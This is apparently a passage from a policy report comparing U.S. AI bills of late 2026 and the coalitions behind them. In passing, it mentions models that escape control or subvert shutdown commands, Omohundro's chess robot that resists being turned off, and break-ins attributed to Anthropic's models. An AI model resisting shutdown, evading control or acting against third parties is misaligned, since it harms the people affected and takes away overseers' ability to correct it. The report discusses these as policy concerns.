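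### The American bills of late 2026

By December 2026 Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The treatment of state laws was a clear change from June. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act made its federal rules a minimum that states may exceed, and Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, called her proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

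A fourth proposal, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September, goes much further. The bill would ban artificial superintelligence to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

| Proposal | Main tools | Capable systems | Incapable systems |
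|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised November 2026 | Independent verifiers and a power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards | Covers catastrophic risk, now including AI that improves itself | Hardly covered |
| MONITOR Act | A licence before any advanced model's release | Covered | Only if the fault appears in an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, safety standards, liability and limits on the growth of capabilities | Covered, including models used only inside a company | Liability might reach some mistakes by frontier models |
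| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban, a pause and a new federal agency | Covered | Not covered, except by accident |

None of the four would cover MiDAS. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule comes closest to covering its victims, since it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The rule would probably cover Anthropic's break-ins. It might also cover a frontier model that wrongly stopped someone's benefits, if a court accepted that the model had acted "against" that person, but it would not cover a simple formula like Idaho's.

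The SAFE AI Act would also let officials impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would effectively let officials ban fully automated AI research, which makes it the first of these bills to address the chain reaction Yudkowsky feared. The bill has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months, which is a long time if its supporters are right about how fast AI is advancing.

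The July FRONTIER text excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so the bill would not cover a lawful autonomous weapon used by the Pentagon, however capable it was. The text also treats a model's safeguards as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Existential risk researchers often weigh harms against benefits, but many would hesitate at a rule that lets a model carry a larger chance of disaster if it is profitable or useful enough.

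Sanders and Casar's summary of the proposed superintelligence ban, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or can easily be modified to do so. Existential risk researchers usually set a much higher bar. Models already on sale match people at a broad range of tasks, so a court might conclude that the bill bans them. This vagueness is serious because individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison. A much more specific part of the summary would have officials supervise the removal of capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands. That part alone would make Omohundro's chess robot illegal, because the robot would resist being turned off.

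Sanders had earlier tried to address both sets of concerns in one bill. In March he introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt data centre construction until Congress passed a law protecting working families, privacy, civil rights and the future of humanity from AI. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) also names civil liberties and healthy labour markets alongside national security, but it would mainly create a programme for testing advanced AI.

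States may act before Congress does. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a report commissioned by Newsom recommended in November letting California cap AI's self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work on it from January.

### What made the alliances hold

People allied fastest against a common opponent. The coalition against the 2025 ban on state laws formed in less than two months. In November 2026, Émile Torres, who had condemned longtermism with Gebru, and Nate Soares, who runs the institute Yudkowsky founded, signed the same statement about Anthropic. The signers accused the company of using talk of safety to win over investors and the public while weakening its own promises. They also included the psychologist Steven Pinker and a campaigner for faster AI known as Beff Jezos.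 The signers could not have written a law together, because some of them want AI development stopped and others want it accelerated.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that Sanders and Bannon have also found common cause against data centres. Such opposition can block a data centre or a bill, but it can also be risky for people who depend on those they oppose. Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety and signed the statement on Anthropic, said many safety groups privately agreed with it but feared for their relationships or future funding.

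The EU case produced more law than any of the others. Documentation and testing by developers would help both sides there, since researchers could use them to look for bias or for signs that a model could escape control. The campaigners stated their different reasons openly, without visible damage. This counts against the idea that they had to keep quiet about them, though the two institutes mostly lobbied separately and never had to defend a joint text.

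Leaving reasons unstated, as Stix and Maas had recommended in some cases, worked best for short statements. Bannon and Rice could both support a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence because nobody asked them to define the term. When Sanders and Casar had to define it, they used wording that may already cover products some of the statement's supporters use every day.

The refusal of the June 2026 draft is the best evidence that an alliance can outlast its first opponent. The draft addressed Steinhauser's main concern, but he still objected, partly because of other people's concerns. Advocates focused on near-term harms have yet to receive anything similar in federal law. The December 2026 bills allow states to protect people from faulty benefits software but don't provide that protection themselves.
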